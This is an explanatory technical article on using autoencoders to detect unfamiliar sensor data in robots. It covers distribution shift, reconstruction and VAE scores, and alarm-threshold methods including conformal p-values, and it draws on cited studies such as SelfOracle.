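# Autoencoder novelty detection for cautious robots in unfamiliar environments

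## Why should a robot check whether its surroundings are familiar?

A robot should check whether its surroundings are familiar because a learned model is dependable only in conditions roughly like those of its training, and robots do not stay in those conditions. Autoencoder novelty detection warns the robot, or the person in charge of it, when its sensor data is unlike the data its software learned from. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. A poor rebuild suggests that the input is unfamiliar, and the robot can respond by slowing down, stopping or falling back on a simpler way of driving.

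McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, trained a network to predict whether a small radio-controlled car would hit something, given a camera image and a planned set of steering commands. The training data were 53,018 short motions recorded in one building, each pairing an image with the sixteen steering commands that followed. They then tested the network on 29,138 motions recorded in a second building, with different hallway widths and different floors, walls and ceilings. Because the test used recordings, the predictions never steered the car. The test assumed that the car would call for a human whenever the network predicted a crash within two seconds, and that the human would always prevent the crash. With calls limited to a tenth of the driving time, an ordinary network would have averted only 50.7%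 of the crashes, and nothing in its output showed that the building was new.

### Distribution shift

The move from one building to another is an example of distribution shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a difference between the probability distribution that generated the training data, which consist of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, and the distribution that generates the data a robot meets in use. Data from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

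The shift can take several forms. If a delivery drone learns to interpret images by day and then flies at night, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). If a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians, the frequency of each answer changes (label shift). If the drone's motors wear out, the same command produces a different motion, so the relation between input and answer changes (concept shift). Sinha and colleagues note that methods for detecting unusual inputs generally apply only to covariate shift. Such methods may miss the worn motors, for example, because every camera image may still look ordinary.

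A robot's own behavior can also create situations that its training data doesn't cover. For example, engineers might collect data with a slow, conservative drone and train a model of how other aircraft react to it. If they then use that model to fly aggressively, the other aircraft will react in ways that don't appear in the data.

Larger models have not removed the problem. Current robot software includes vision-language-action policies, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes these policies as still sensitive to changes in conditions at deployment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that even changes too subtle to notice may put a policy in situations that its training data covers too thinly to be relied on.

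### Why the model answers anyway

A neural network computes an output from any image of the right size through a fixed series of arithmetic steps, none of which compares the image with the training set. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Even when an image belongs to none of the classes, the softmax still divides all of the probability among them.

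One might hope that the spread would at least be even, so that low confidence gave the problem away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network the opposite happens. In a ReLU network each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within a region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by an ever larger number α. Beyond some point αx never leaves its region again, and the lead of class *k* over class *r* in that region is

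α (v_k − v_r)·x + (a_k − a_r),

where the v's are the region's weights and the a's its constants. Unless two classes have identical weights, the leading class pulls away without limit for almost any starting *x*. Softmax works on exponentials of the scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits. For images, the evidence comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues cite several in which networks made high-confidence predictions on pictures unrelated to their training data.

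Bayesian methods are the usual remedy. They average predictions over many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data, and treat disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues argue that this addresses the wrong problem. It accounts for having too few samples of a familiar kind of input, but a vision system that learned to drive in cities may make senseless predictions on country roads however well the averaging works. A model's own uncertainty is therefore a poor test of whether the surroundings are familiar, though it is still useful. On the recorded car data, a group of networks, each trained on a resampled version of the data, would have averted 65.2% of crashes, against 50.7% for the single network at the same limit on calls.

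### Novel, uncertain, wrong, dangerous

Much confusion in this field comes from treating four different conditions as one. Each can occur without the other three.

A novel input does not always make a robot less safe. McAllister and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings and then enters a building with black ones. The image is new, but the ceiling's color has no bearing on collisions, so the network can still predict them correctly and confidently.

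A robot can be uncertain about something familiar. Suppose a household robot arm is sorting laundry and gives a half-folded garment, of a kind it has handled many times, a 55% chance of being a shirt and a 45% chance of being a pillowcase. The arm correctly puts it with the shirts, and a mistake would have done no harm.

An error can be harmless too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose detector misses a distant bird of a breed absent from its training images. Make the bird a common pigeon, and the miss becomes a confident error on a familiar kind of input. As long as the bird is far away, no collision follows. (A nearby tree would be another matter.)

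A situation can be dangerous but familiar. The radio-controlled car's network was trained on data that included collisions, so a wall filling the camera frame resembles images in the training data. The network correctly predicts a crash with high confidence. A novelty detector should not flag this image, because avoiding the wall is the collision predictor's job.

A novelty score measures whether the robot's input is unfamiliar, but the people around the robot care whether it makes a mistake. How well novelty predicts mistakes has to be measured, and the best clean measurement comes from image classifiers, not robots. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels of which images were novel, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have caught. Even when the novel images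 showed classes the network had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the novelty came from altered lighting, blur or deliberate tampering. A perfect detector can also raise needless alarms. When images were brightened by a factor of two, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so about four in five alarms on the brightened images would have been needless.

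### What an autoencoder adds

An autoencoder measures familiarity directly, without relying on the robot's main model. It passes each input through a narrow middle layer, which reduces it to a short list of numbers called the latent code, and then rebuilds the input from that code alone. The code is too short to hold every detail of an arbitrary image, so the network learns to encode whatever recurs in the training data, such as the lines of a corridor or the edges of a road. It can then rebuild inputs with the same regularities almost intact, but it usually distorts others. The size of the distortion, called the reconstruction error, serves as the novelty score. The main practical advantage is that training needs only ordinary data, so nobody has to collect crashes or guess in advance what strange things the robot will meet. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty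 Detection* (2025) still lists autoencoders among the most common ways to build a learned novelty detector. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses the method in its simplest form, training an autoencoder on gait data from an intact four-legged robot and treating a large reconstruction error as a sign of damage.

### Counting alarms and mistakes

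The robot treats an input as novel and raises an alarm when the input's score exceeds a threshold. It can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, which is raising an alarm when caution was not needed, and a miss, which is failing to raise one when it was needed. For a robot that stops when an alarm is raised, McAllister and colleagues count an unnecessary stop as a false alarm and a crash as a miss.

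The same alarm can be right or wrong depending on whether the test is for novelty or for danger. A simulated experiment supplies numbers to show this. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action policy, through 100 attempts at simulated handling tasks with a normal camera image and 100 with a black rectangle covering part of it. It succeeded in 57 of the normal attempts and 17 of the obstructed ones. Imagine adding a flawless novelty detector that sounds for every obstructed attempt and for no others:

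| | Attempt failed | Attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (image obstructed) | 83 | 17 (false alarms for failure) |
| No alarm (image normal) | 43 (misses for failure) | 57 |

This detector classifies every input correctly as novel or familiar. But when it is used to predict task failure, which stands in here for danger, it raises 17 false alarms and misses 43 of 126 failures. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the detector already separates novel from familiar inputs perfectly. In real detectors, the scores of novel and familiar inputs also overlap, so a higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

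Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without first choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three novel inputs score 4, 7 and 9 and three familiar ones score 2, 5 and 6, the novel input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

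A policy's own confidence can be a poor predictor of failure. The same measure, AUROC, can also show how well low confidence ranks failures above successes. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested in simulation whether OpenVLA was less confident in its actions during attempts that later failed. The AUROC was 0.4485, slightly worse than guessing, even without any deliberate change to the surroundings. Retraining the policy on its own successes and failures raised the AUROC for the same measure of confidence to 0.7327, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%.

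A monitor with a high AUROC can still give too many warnings to be useful. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal activity that reached an AUROC of 0.972 at detecting the moments shortly before a failure. When they set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with a normal image, it still gave 3.32 separate warnings per normal attempt. Each attempt contains so many time steps that even a small share above the threshold causes repeated interruptions.

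### Detectors before 2017

The idea is much older than deep learning. Kohonen and Oja described a novelty filter in 1976. *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) uses a later term for it, autoencoder. The trained filter responds to any input with something it has learned, and the difference between the input and the output shows what is new.

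Pomerleau used image reconstruction on a real vehicle in the early 1990s. The driving network in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* computed a steering direction from a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 units. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that had to rebuild the image from the same few internal units used for steering. Over a quarter-mile of road that widened from one lane to two, reconstruction error and steering error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weak evidence, because the drive was short and had only one large change, and any two quantities that jump at the same spot will correlate well. But the design was sound in principle, because steering and reconstruction used the same internal code, so a scene that the code could not represent was likely to disrupt both. An autoencoder trained separately from the steering network lacks that link.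 The vehicle drove faster when reconstruction was good, and it chose between networks trained for different roads by picking the one with the lowest reconstruction error, at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour.

*A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) turned reconstruction into a general classification method. Its system, Hippo, learned to rebuild examples of only one class, then classified a new example as a member if it could rebuild it accurately. Current thresholded detectors work in essentially the same way.

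Marsland and colleagues tested novelty detection in corridors on a physical robot, a Nomad 200 with sixteen sonar sensors. Their detector was a self-organising map, a grid of units that each learn to represent one kind of sonar reading. A unit's response weakened as its reading recurred. Total novelty over a ten-metre run fell from 9.17 on the first pass to 0.30 by the sixth. It was 3.38 when the robot first entered a similar corridor, and 9.68 in a wider one with a glass wall. In a companion paper, *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, they let the map forget, and a closed door it had learned gradually became novel again. The robot followed the wall throughout, whatever the novelty score. They intended the detector for inspection, where a novel reading is something to look at more closely.

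Sofman, Neuman and colleagues (2011), in *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots*, used novelty detection to protect robots. Their detector kept updating while the robot worked, and they tested it on two physical outdoor robots. They proposed that a robot that detects an unfamiliar place should either avoid it or stop and call for human help. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar surroundings and had the robot automatically return to a safe way of driving when it found them.

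## How does an autoencoder turn sensor data into a novelty score?

An autoencoder produces a novelty score by compressing a sensor reading, rebuilding it, and measuring how far the rebuilt version is from the original. Suppose a robot in a corridor has two range sensors, one pointing left and one right. While it drives down the middle, the two distances are nearly equal, so the autoencoder can compress them into one number, called the code. In this example, the code is their mean, and the output uses that mean for both readings. For readings of 2.0 and 2.2 metres, the code is 2.1 and the output is (2.1, 2.1). Each reading is off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01. When the robot passes an open door on the right, the readings become 2.0 and 4.0, and the output becomes (3.0, 3.0). Each reading is now off by 1.0, so the error is 1.0, which is 100 times the earlier error.

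A real autoencoder has thousands of inputs instead of two, and it has to learn from data which regularities allow the compression.

### From recordings to a score

Engineers first record sensor data in the conditions the robot should handle. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle for a simulated self-driving car. They trained it on 124,638 camera images from ten laps of each of three tracks, covering both directions. Such recordings define what counts as familiar, so dusk will be novel if nobody drives at dusk while recording. Any odd event left in the recordings will count as normal.

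The next step is preprocessing. Stefanuk and Skonieczny (2022), in *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders*, used images recorded by the Mars rover Curiosity and photographs of terrain resembling the Moon's. They shrank the Moon-like photographs to a fifth of their width and height and evened out the brightness to reduce the effect of lighting. They then blurred the images slightly and rescaled the pixel values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A robot has to apply exactly the same steps when deployed. The scaling also sets the units of the score. Pixel values from 0 to 255 give a mean squared error 65,025 times as large as the same pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, so raw scores from two papers are rarely comparable.

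Two neural networks do the compressing and rebuilding. The encoder *f* turns an input *x* into the latent code *z* = *f*(*x*), and the decoder *g* turns the code into a rebuilt input *x′* = *g*(*z*). Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to minimise the average error over the *N* training examples:

(1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − g(f(xₙ))‖²

Nobody has to label the data, because each input is its own correct answer. After training, the weights stay fixed. For an image of width *W*, height *H* and *C* color channels, the mean squared error between the input and the rebuilt image is

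d(x, x′) = (1 / (W·H·C)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_c (x[c][i,j] − x′[c][i,j])²

where *i* and *j* give the pixel's position and *c* the channel.

The reconstruction error can serve directly as the novelty score, which the robot compares with a threshold. But a single frame spoiled by glare can produce a spike, so SelfOracle averages the errors of the last *k* frames. A one-frame spike then raises the score by only 1/*k* of its height. Averaging also means that a real change takes several frames to show up in full.

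*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates the method on an easy case. An autoencoder trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits scored 10,001 test images, one of which showed a shoe. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062.

### Why unfamiliar inputs usually rebuild badly

The code has far fewer numbers than the input. One of Stefanuk and Skonieczny's autoencoders compresses a 64-by-64 image with three color channels from 12,288 values to 32. Because the code is so small, training gets the lowest error when the code records how the training images differ from one another and the decoder supplies what they have in common. When an input breaks the common pattern, the details that the code can't represent are lost, and the decoder replaces them with typical ones. In the corridor, the common pattern is that the two readings are equal, and the code can't represent a difference between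 them.

An autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, but this isn't guaranteed. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) point out in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction of familiar inputs, while detection also requires inaccurate reconstruction of unfamiliar ones. A network that copied every possible input perfectly would reach the lowest possible training error, but its reconstruction error couldn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

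In the corridor example, readings of 20 and 20 metres give an error of zero, even if the robot has never been in such a wide space. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the same thing happens in every fully trained linear autoencoder, meaning one without nonlinear steps. With a code of *d* numbers, such a network projects each input onto the flat *d*-dimensional surface that best fits the training data. A point already on the surface projects onto itself, so its error is zero. The surface extends without limit, so it contains points arbitrarily far from the training data. They have no general proof for nonlinear networks, but they constructed artificial images that were rebuilt more accurately than any of the digits used in training.

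An autoencoder can detect novelty without a narrow code. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) tested networks whose code was at least as large as the input, and networks with skip connections, which carry data from encoder to decoder around the code. Such networks could in principle copy any input, but they did not. With everyday photographs as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the novel data, the best AUROC was 0.696 with a narrow code and no skip connections, 0.849 with a narrow code and skip connections, and 0.840 with a large code and skip connections. When the familiar data were pictures of clothing and the novel data were handwritten digits, a narrow code without skip connections did slightly better than the other designs. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the network's nonlinearity and side effects of the training procedure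 also prevent exact copying. So the usual explanation for why autoencoders copy novel inputs poorly, that the code is too small, is at best incomplete.

### Other ways to compare the input with the output

Mean squared error treats each pixel separately. If the decoder draws a lane marking correctly but two pixels too far left, the error is high both where the marking should be and where it now is. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern. For patches *p* and *q* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_pq,

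SSIM(p, q) = (2μ_p μ_q + a)(2σ_pq + b) / [(μ_p² + μ_q² + a)(σ_p² + σ_q² + b)]

where *a* and *b* are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches give 1. A program slides the patch across the image and averages the results, and one minus the average can serve as the novelty score. *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders* (2018) notes that SSIM is less sensitive to small misplacements in the rebuilt image. The two measures can disagree strongly. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two comparisons have almost the same mean squared error, 91.7 and 90.6, but SSIM values of 0.64 and 0.98.

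Another option is to measure the error in a feature space. A second network *h* processes the original and rebuilt images, and the score is the distance between the results, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖². *h* might be an object-recognition network, whose internal values depend more on shapes than on individual pixels. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) compares the network's final outputs for the two images. If *h* is the robot's own steering network, the score measures whether the lost detail would change the steering. However, the score misses anything that *h* ignores, including hazards *h* never learned to recognise.

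The comparison can also involve time. One version of SelfOracle predicts the current frame from the *k* frames before it and scores the difference:

‖x_t − F(x_{t−k}, …, x_{t−1})‖²

This is strictly a forecaster, not an autoencoder, because its inputs don't include the frame it has to produce. It measures whether the scene changes as expected, so an ordinary image that arrives at the wrong moment can score high, and an abrupt but harmless turn can also raise the score. On the simulated tracks, the forecaster and a variational autoencoder were the best versions overall at warning of crashes and departures from the road.

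### Scores from a variational autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder, or VAE, outputs two values for each number in the code: a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. During training, the program draws the code at random, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder then rebuilds the input from that draw. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from the reference distribution. With a standard normal reference, it is

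KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A code number with standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL penalty if its mean is 0, and adds 4.5 if its mean is 3. The weight on this penalty, β, is 1 in an ordinary VAE. A larger β pulls the codes more strongly toward the reference distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Researchers take different scores from the same kind of network. Stefanuk and Skonieczny simply used the mean squared error of the rebuilt image. Others use the likelihood bound,

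ln p(x) ≥ E[ln p(x|z)] − KL

The left side is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the input, which usually takes too much computation to evaluate. The right side is computable, and its negative serves as the score. E stands for the average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Under the assumption that the decoder's errors are normally distributed with a fixed variance *s*², the first term on the right is a constant minus the summed squared error divided by 2*s*². (Yong and Brintrup use the same assumption to interpret an ordinary autoencoder's error as a likelihood.) The score is then a reconstruction error plus a penalty for an unusual code, and *s* sets their relative weight. Because the formula gives only a lower bound, a high score does not prove that the model assigns the input a low probability density.

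The KL term alone can also serve as the score. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) did this on a Duckiebot, a small physical robot car, in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*. Their VAE encoded each input as 30 numbers, and the score was the sum of the KL terms for only the numbers that responded most to novelty.

Divergence in the latent code is a separate score from reconstruction error, although papers often group the two. It needs no decoder after training because it doesn't compare an output with the input. In the corridor example, readings of 1.1 and 3.1 have the same code as readings of 2.0 and 2.2, their mean of 2.1. Any score computed from the code alone is therefore identical for both pairs, but the reconstruction error is 1.0 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Readings of 20 and 20 have a reconstruction error of zero, even though their code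 is far from anything in training.

Experiments also show that neither reconstruction error nor a code-based score is always better. In *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on simulated images of empty highways and tested whether images with vehicles scored higher. Their code-based score used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training codes, instead of KL divergence. On greyscale images from one simulator, it reached an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with just over 0.7 for reconstruction error. On more detailed color images from another simulator, their best network reached 0.993 with reconstruction error and only 0.678 with the code.

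### Depth, lidar, joint and force data

A depth image has a single channel, and each pixel holds a distance. Mean squared error still works, but distant surfaces dominate it. A rebuilt distance that is 10% off adds 0.01 to the sum for a wall one metre away and 4 for a wall twenty metres away. Taking the logarithm of each distance first makes equal percentage errors count equally. Depth sensors also often get no usable return from glass or very dark surfaces. If the software records those pixels as zero, a rebuilt distance of five metres adds 25 to the sum even though the sensor measured nothing there. Averaging over only the valid pixels avoids this.

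A flat lidar scan is a list of distances, so the formula applies directly. A three-dimensional scan is a cloud of points in no fixed order. Designers can arrange the points by beam angle into something like a depth image, or use a measure that ignores order. The Chamfer distance, for example, is the average squared distance from each point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other.

Joint and force data have channels in different units. An error of 0.05 metres in a limb's position adds 0.0025 to a sum of squares, while an error of 2 amps in a motor current adds 4. Without rescaling, the score would measure almost only current. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* takes limb position, limb velocity and two motor currents from recordings of a physical robot, scales each to run from 0 to 1, then compresses the four values to two.

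Scaling the inputs is not the only solution. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, used data from physical robot arms that plugged in cables, drove screws and polished metal. They found no gain from standardising the inputs and left them as they were. Instead they computed a separate error for each channel *i* over a window of *T* time steps,

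Lᵢ = (1/T) Σ_t |x_t(i) − x′_t(i)|

and, where they wanted one combined score, rescaled each channel's error to its own range first. This stops a large error in one channel from hiding a small but important one in another. The separate errors also show which sensor is responsible.

The window matters because a single force reading means little by itself. A push of ten newtons may be normal while a plug slides into its socket and alarming while the arm moves through free air. Grambow and colleagues used windows of 100 time steps, or a fifth of a second, and moved the window forward one step at a time. Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026), in *SlipSense*, used a shorter window of 50 milliseconds to detect slips of a physical four-legged robot's foot. It holds 25 samples of eight channels: six inertial measurements and the rates of change of two sideways forces. They trained the autoencoder only on moments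 when the foot was pressing on high-grip ground. Their score adds up the absolute errors across channels and averages over time:

ε = (1/T) Σ_t Σᵢ |x_t(i) − x′_t(i)|

Absolute errors grow in proportion to the deviation rather than its square, so one extreme sample has less influence. A long window captures slower patterns, but a sudden slip at first fills only a small part of it, so the score takes longer to rise.

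### Error maps

The score for an image is an average over pixels. Leaving out that average gives an error map, a picture in which each pixel's brightness shows how badly the decoder rebuilt that spot:

e[i,j] = (1/C) Σ_c (x[c][i,j] − x′[c][i,j])²

Averaging the map gives the mean squared error. In Mosin and colleagues' simulated images, a yellow car on the highway stands out in the map. In the photographs of real roads they also tested, the edges of tree crowns had large errors too, and the score separated roads with vehicles from empty ones only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.613. The map can therefore show that a high score comes from foliage rather than the object of interest.

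It can also reveal large errors in a small area, which barely change the average. An object that covers 1% of the image and has a squared error of 0.2 at each of its pixels raises the score by only 0.002, and a slightly blurrier background could raise it by the same amount.

Error maps locate novelty only roughly, though. When the robot in the corridor passed the open door, only the right-hand reading changed, but both readings had equally large errors. The unusual reading had shifted the code, which every output depends on. In images, too, an unfamiliar object may cause the autoencoder to rebuild the ordinary surroundings poorly.

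### Code size, image resolution and training length

The settings that rebuild images most accurately are often not the best for detecting novelty. On the Mars images, Stefanuk and Skonieczny's ordinary autoencoder had a validation error of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.68. Their VAE produced blurrier images, with an error of 0.58, and reached an AUROC of 0.70. The difference in AUROC is small, but doubling the error did not make detection worse. Detection depends on the gap between the errors on familiar and novel inputs, and a sharper decoder may reduce both errors together.

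Cai and colleagues measured the effect of code size on medical images, with these AUROCs for telling healthy from abnormal:

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

A large code lets too much of the abnormal content through to the output, while a very small one rebuilds even healthy images badly. Cai and colleagues argue that the code should hold exactly as much information as the normal data contain, which would explain why the best size differs between the columns. By the same reasoning, a robot that crosses varied terrain should need a larger code than one that patrols a single corridor. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023), a study of manufacturing defects, similarly found that a code of 16 numbers separated normal from abnormal samples better than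 codes of 2 or 128, although the code of 128 rebuilt the samples more accurately.

Image resolution involves a similar compromise. Shrinking an image tenfold turns an obstacle ten pixels wide into a single pixel, which hardly affects the average error. A larger image preserves the obstacle, but also the fine texture of gravel and leaves, which a narrow code cannot hold, so the error on familiar scenes rises. Larger images also take longer to process. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a search over image sizes from 24 by 32 to 150 by 200 pixels for a Duckiebot detector that works on optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. Compared with a baseline at 120 by 160 pixels, the best configurations cut response time by 32.2% to 83.5%. The search also varied other settings, so image size does not account for all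 of the reduction.

Training length has the least predictable effect. Mosin and colleagues trained four network designs on each of two simulated datasets, for either 50 or 1,000 passes through the training images. On the simpler dataset, longer training raised the AUROC of the reconstruction error for all four designs, in one case from 0.405 to 0.976. On the more detailed dataset, it raised the AUROC for two designs and lowered it for the other two, in one case from 0.884 to 0.332, which means that empty roads usually scored higher than roads with vehicles. The detailed dataset had only 98 test images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Mosin and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting in the error curves for the longer runs. To decide when to stop training, developers therefore need to test on some unfamiliar input as well as track the reconstruction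 error on familiar data.

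## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers set the threshold by scoring data known to be familiar and choosing a value that only a small share of those scores exceed, usually 1% or 5%. At best, this guarantees that alarms will be rare while the surroundings stay familiar. None of the usual methods guarantees an alarm when the surroundings change.

### Percentiles and fitted curves

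The simplest method is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the familiar scores. With 1,000 scores, the 99th percentile is the 990th smallest, so ten scores lie above it. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* describes how this rule developed. Japkowicz and colleagues based their threshold on the largest training error, and Richter and Roy used the 99th percentile instead, which a single odd image can't move far. The choice of percentile depends on how disruptive an alarm is. Yuhas and colleagues went as low as the 80th percentile on their Duckiebot.

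A percentile is no help with very rare events, because 1,000 scores can't show which value only one familiar frame in 10,000 would exceed. A fitted curve extends beyond the data. For SelfOracle, their monitor for simulated cars, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers. Its density at a reconstruction error *e* is

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

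where α sets the curve's shape, β sets its scale, and Γ is a function that extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The reason for choosing this curve is that if each pixel's error is roughly normal, the sum of the squared errors is roughly gamma.

A program finds the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. For any α, the best β is α divided by the mean error, so only α needs a numerical search. The threshold is the error value that has the chosen share of the fitted curve above it. For one VAE, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, or a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a 5% share and 0.065 for 1%.

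The fit is least certain in the tail, where the threshold lies. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, found that the scores of some monitors followed no standard distribution. They set the threshold 10% above the highest score from seven normal laps.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction avoids any assumption about the curve. An engineer sets aside *n* familiar scores, called the calibration set, and the robot ranks each new score against them:

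p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

Suppose two of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the robot raises an alarm whenever p is at or below a set limit, it would raise one here with a limit of 0.05 but not with a limit of 0.01.

This works because a new score from the same conditions as the other 99 is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so its chance of landing in the top three is 3%. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally probable, so the result holds even if the autoencoder is bad.

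The added 1 counts the new score itself, which matters when data are scarce. If the threshold is the 19th smallest of 20 calibration scores, a new score from a familiar input has a 2 in 21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it, not the 5% that the uncorrected percentile suggests. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so calls its error level approximate. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% false-alarm limit needs at least 999 calibration scores.

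The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer could have collected. With 99 scores and a 5% limit, nine out of ten sets give a true rate between about 2% and 9%.

### Why the scores should come from held-back data

The autoencoder is trained to reduce its errors on the training images, so it usually reconstructs new images from the same corridor slightly less well. A threshold set from training errors therefore tends to be too low, and the robot raises more false alarms on familiar scenes than the engineer intended. The conformal argument also fails with training scores, because a new image's score is then more likely than the others to rank high.

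Holding back random frames doesn't fix this, because at 10 frames a second almost every held-back frame has a near-copy in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier. It is safer to hold back whole drives, as Ayerdi and colleagues did with their seven laps. SelfOracle's gamma curve, by contrast, was fitted to errors on the training images.

### SelfOracle's results and later tests

Later studies still use SelfOracle as a baseline. Stocco and Calzana tested it entirely in simulation. Three driving networks each drove two laps of three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the training data. The other seven added a day-and-night cycle, one kind of weather (rain, snow or fog), or both, and the effects grew and faded over 60 seconds. SelfOracle scored the recorded frames afterwards, so no alarm slowed a car. A prediction counted as correct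 if an alarm fell within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

Stocco and Calzana report in their introduction that SelfOracle predicted 77% of these events, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. The detailed results don't support that combination. The 77% belongs to the 5% threshold, as the figures for the VAE version show:

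| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms for danger in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

At the 5% setting, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions came before a crash or departure. Stocco and Calzana also advise caution about the six seconds. The injected weather built up steadily, so the images were already strange long before anything went wrong.

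They cite how close 4.6% is to 5% as evidence that the gamma curve fits. The comparison is inexact, though, because they fitted the curve to single frames but counted false alarms in three-second windows, after smoothing the scores.

A good ranking of inputs doesn't ensure a good threshold. SelfOracle's forecasting version had almost the same AUROC as the VAE, 0.915 against 0.924. But at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of the events and raised no false alarms in normal driving, so its threshold was much too high. *DeepGuard* (2021), which tested a similar monitor in simulation, reports that detection fell to about zero at a 1% setting, so it uses 5%.

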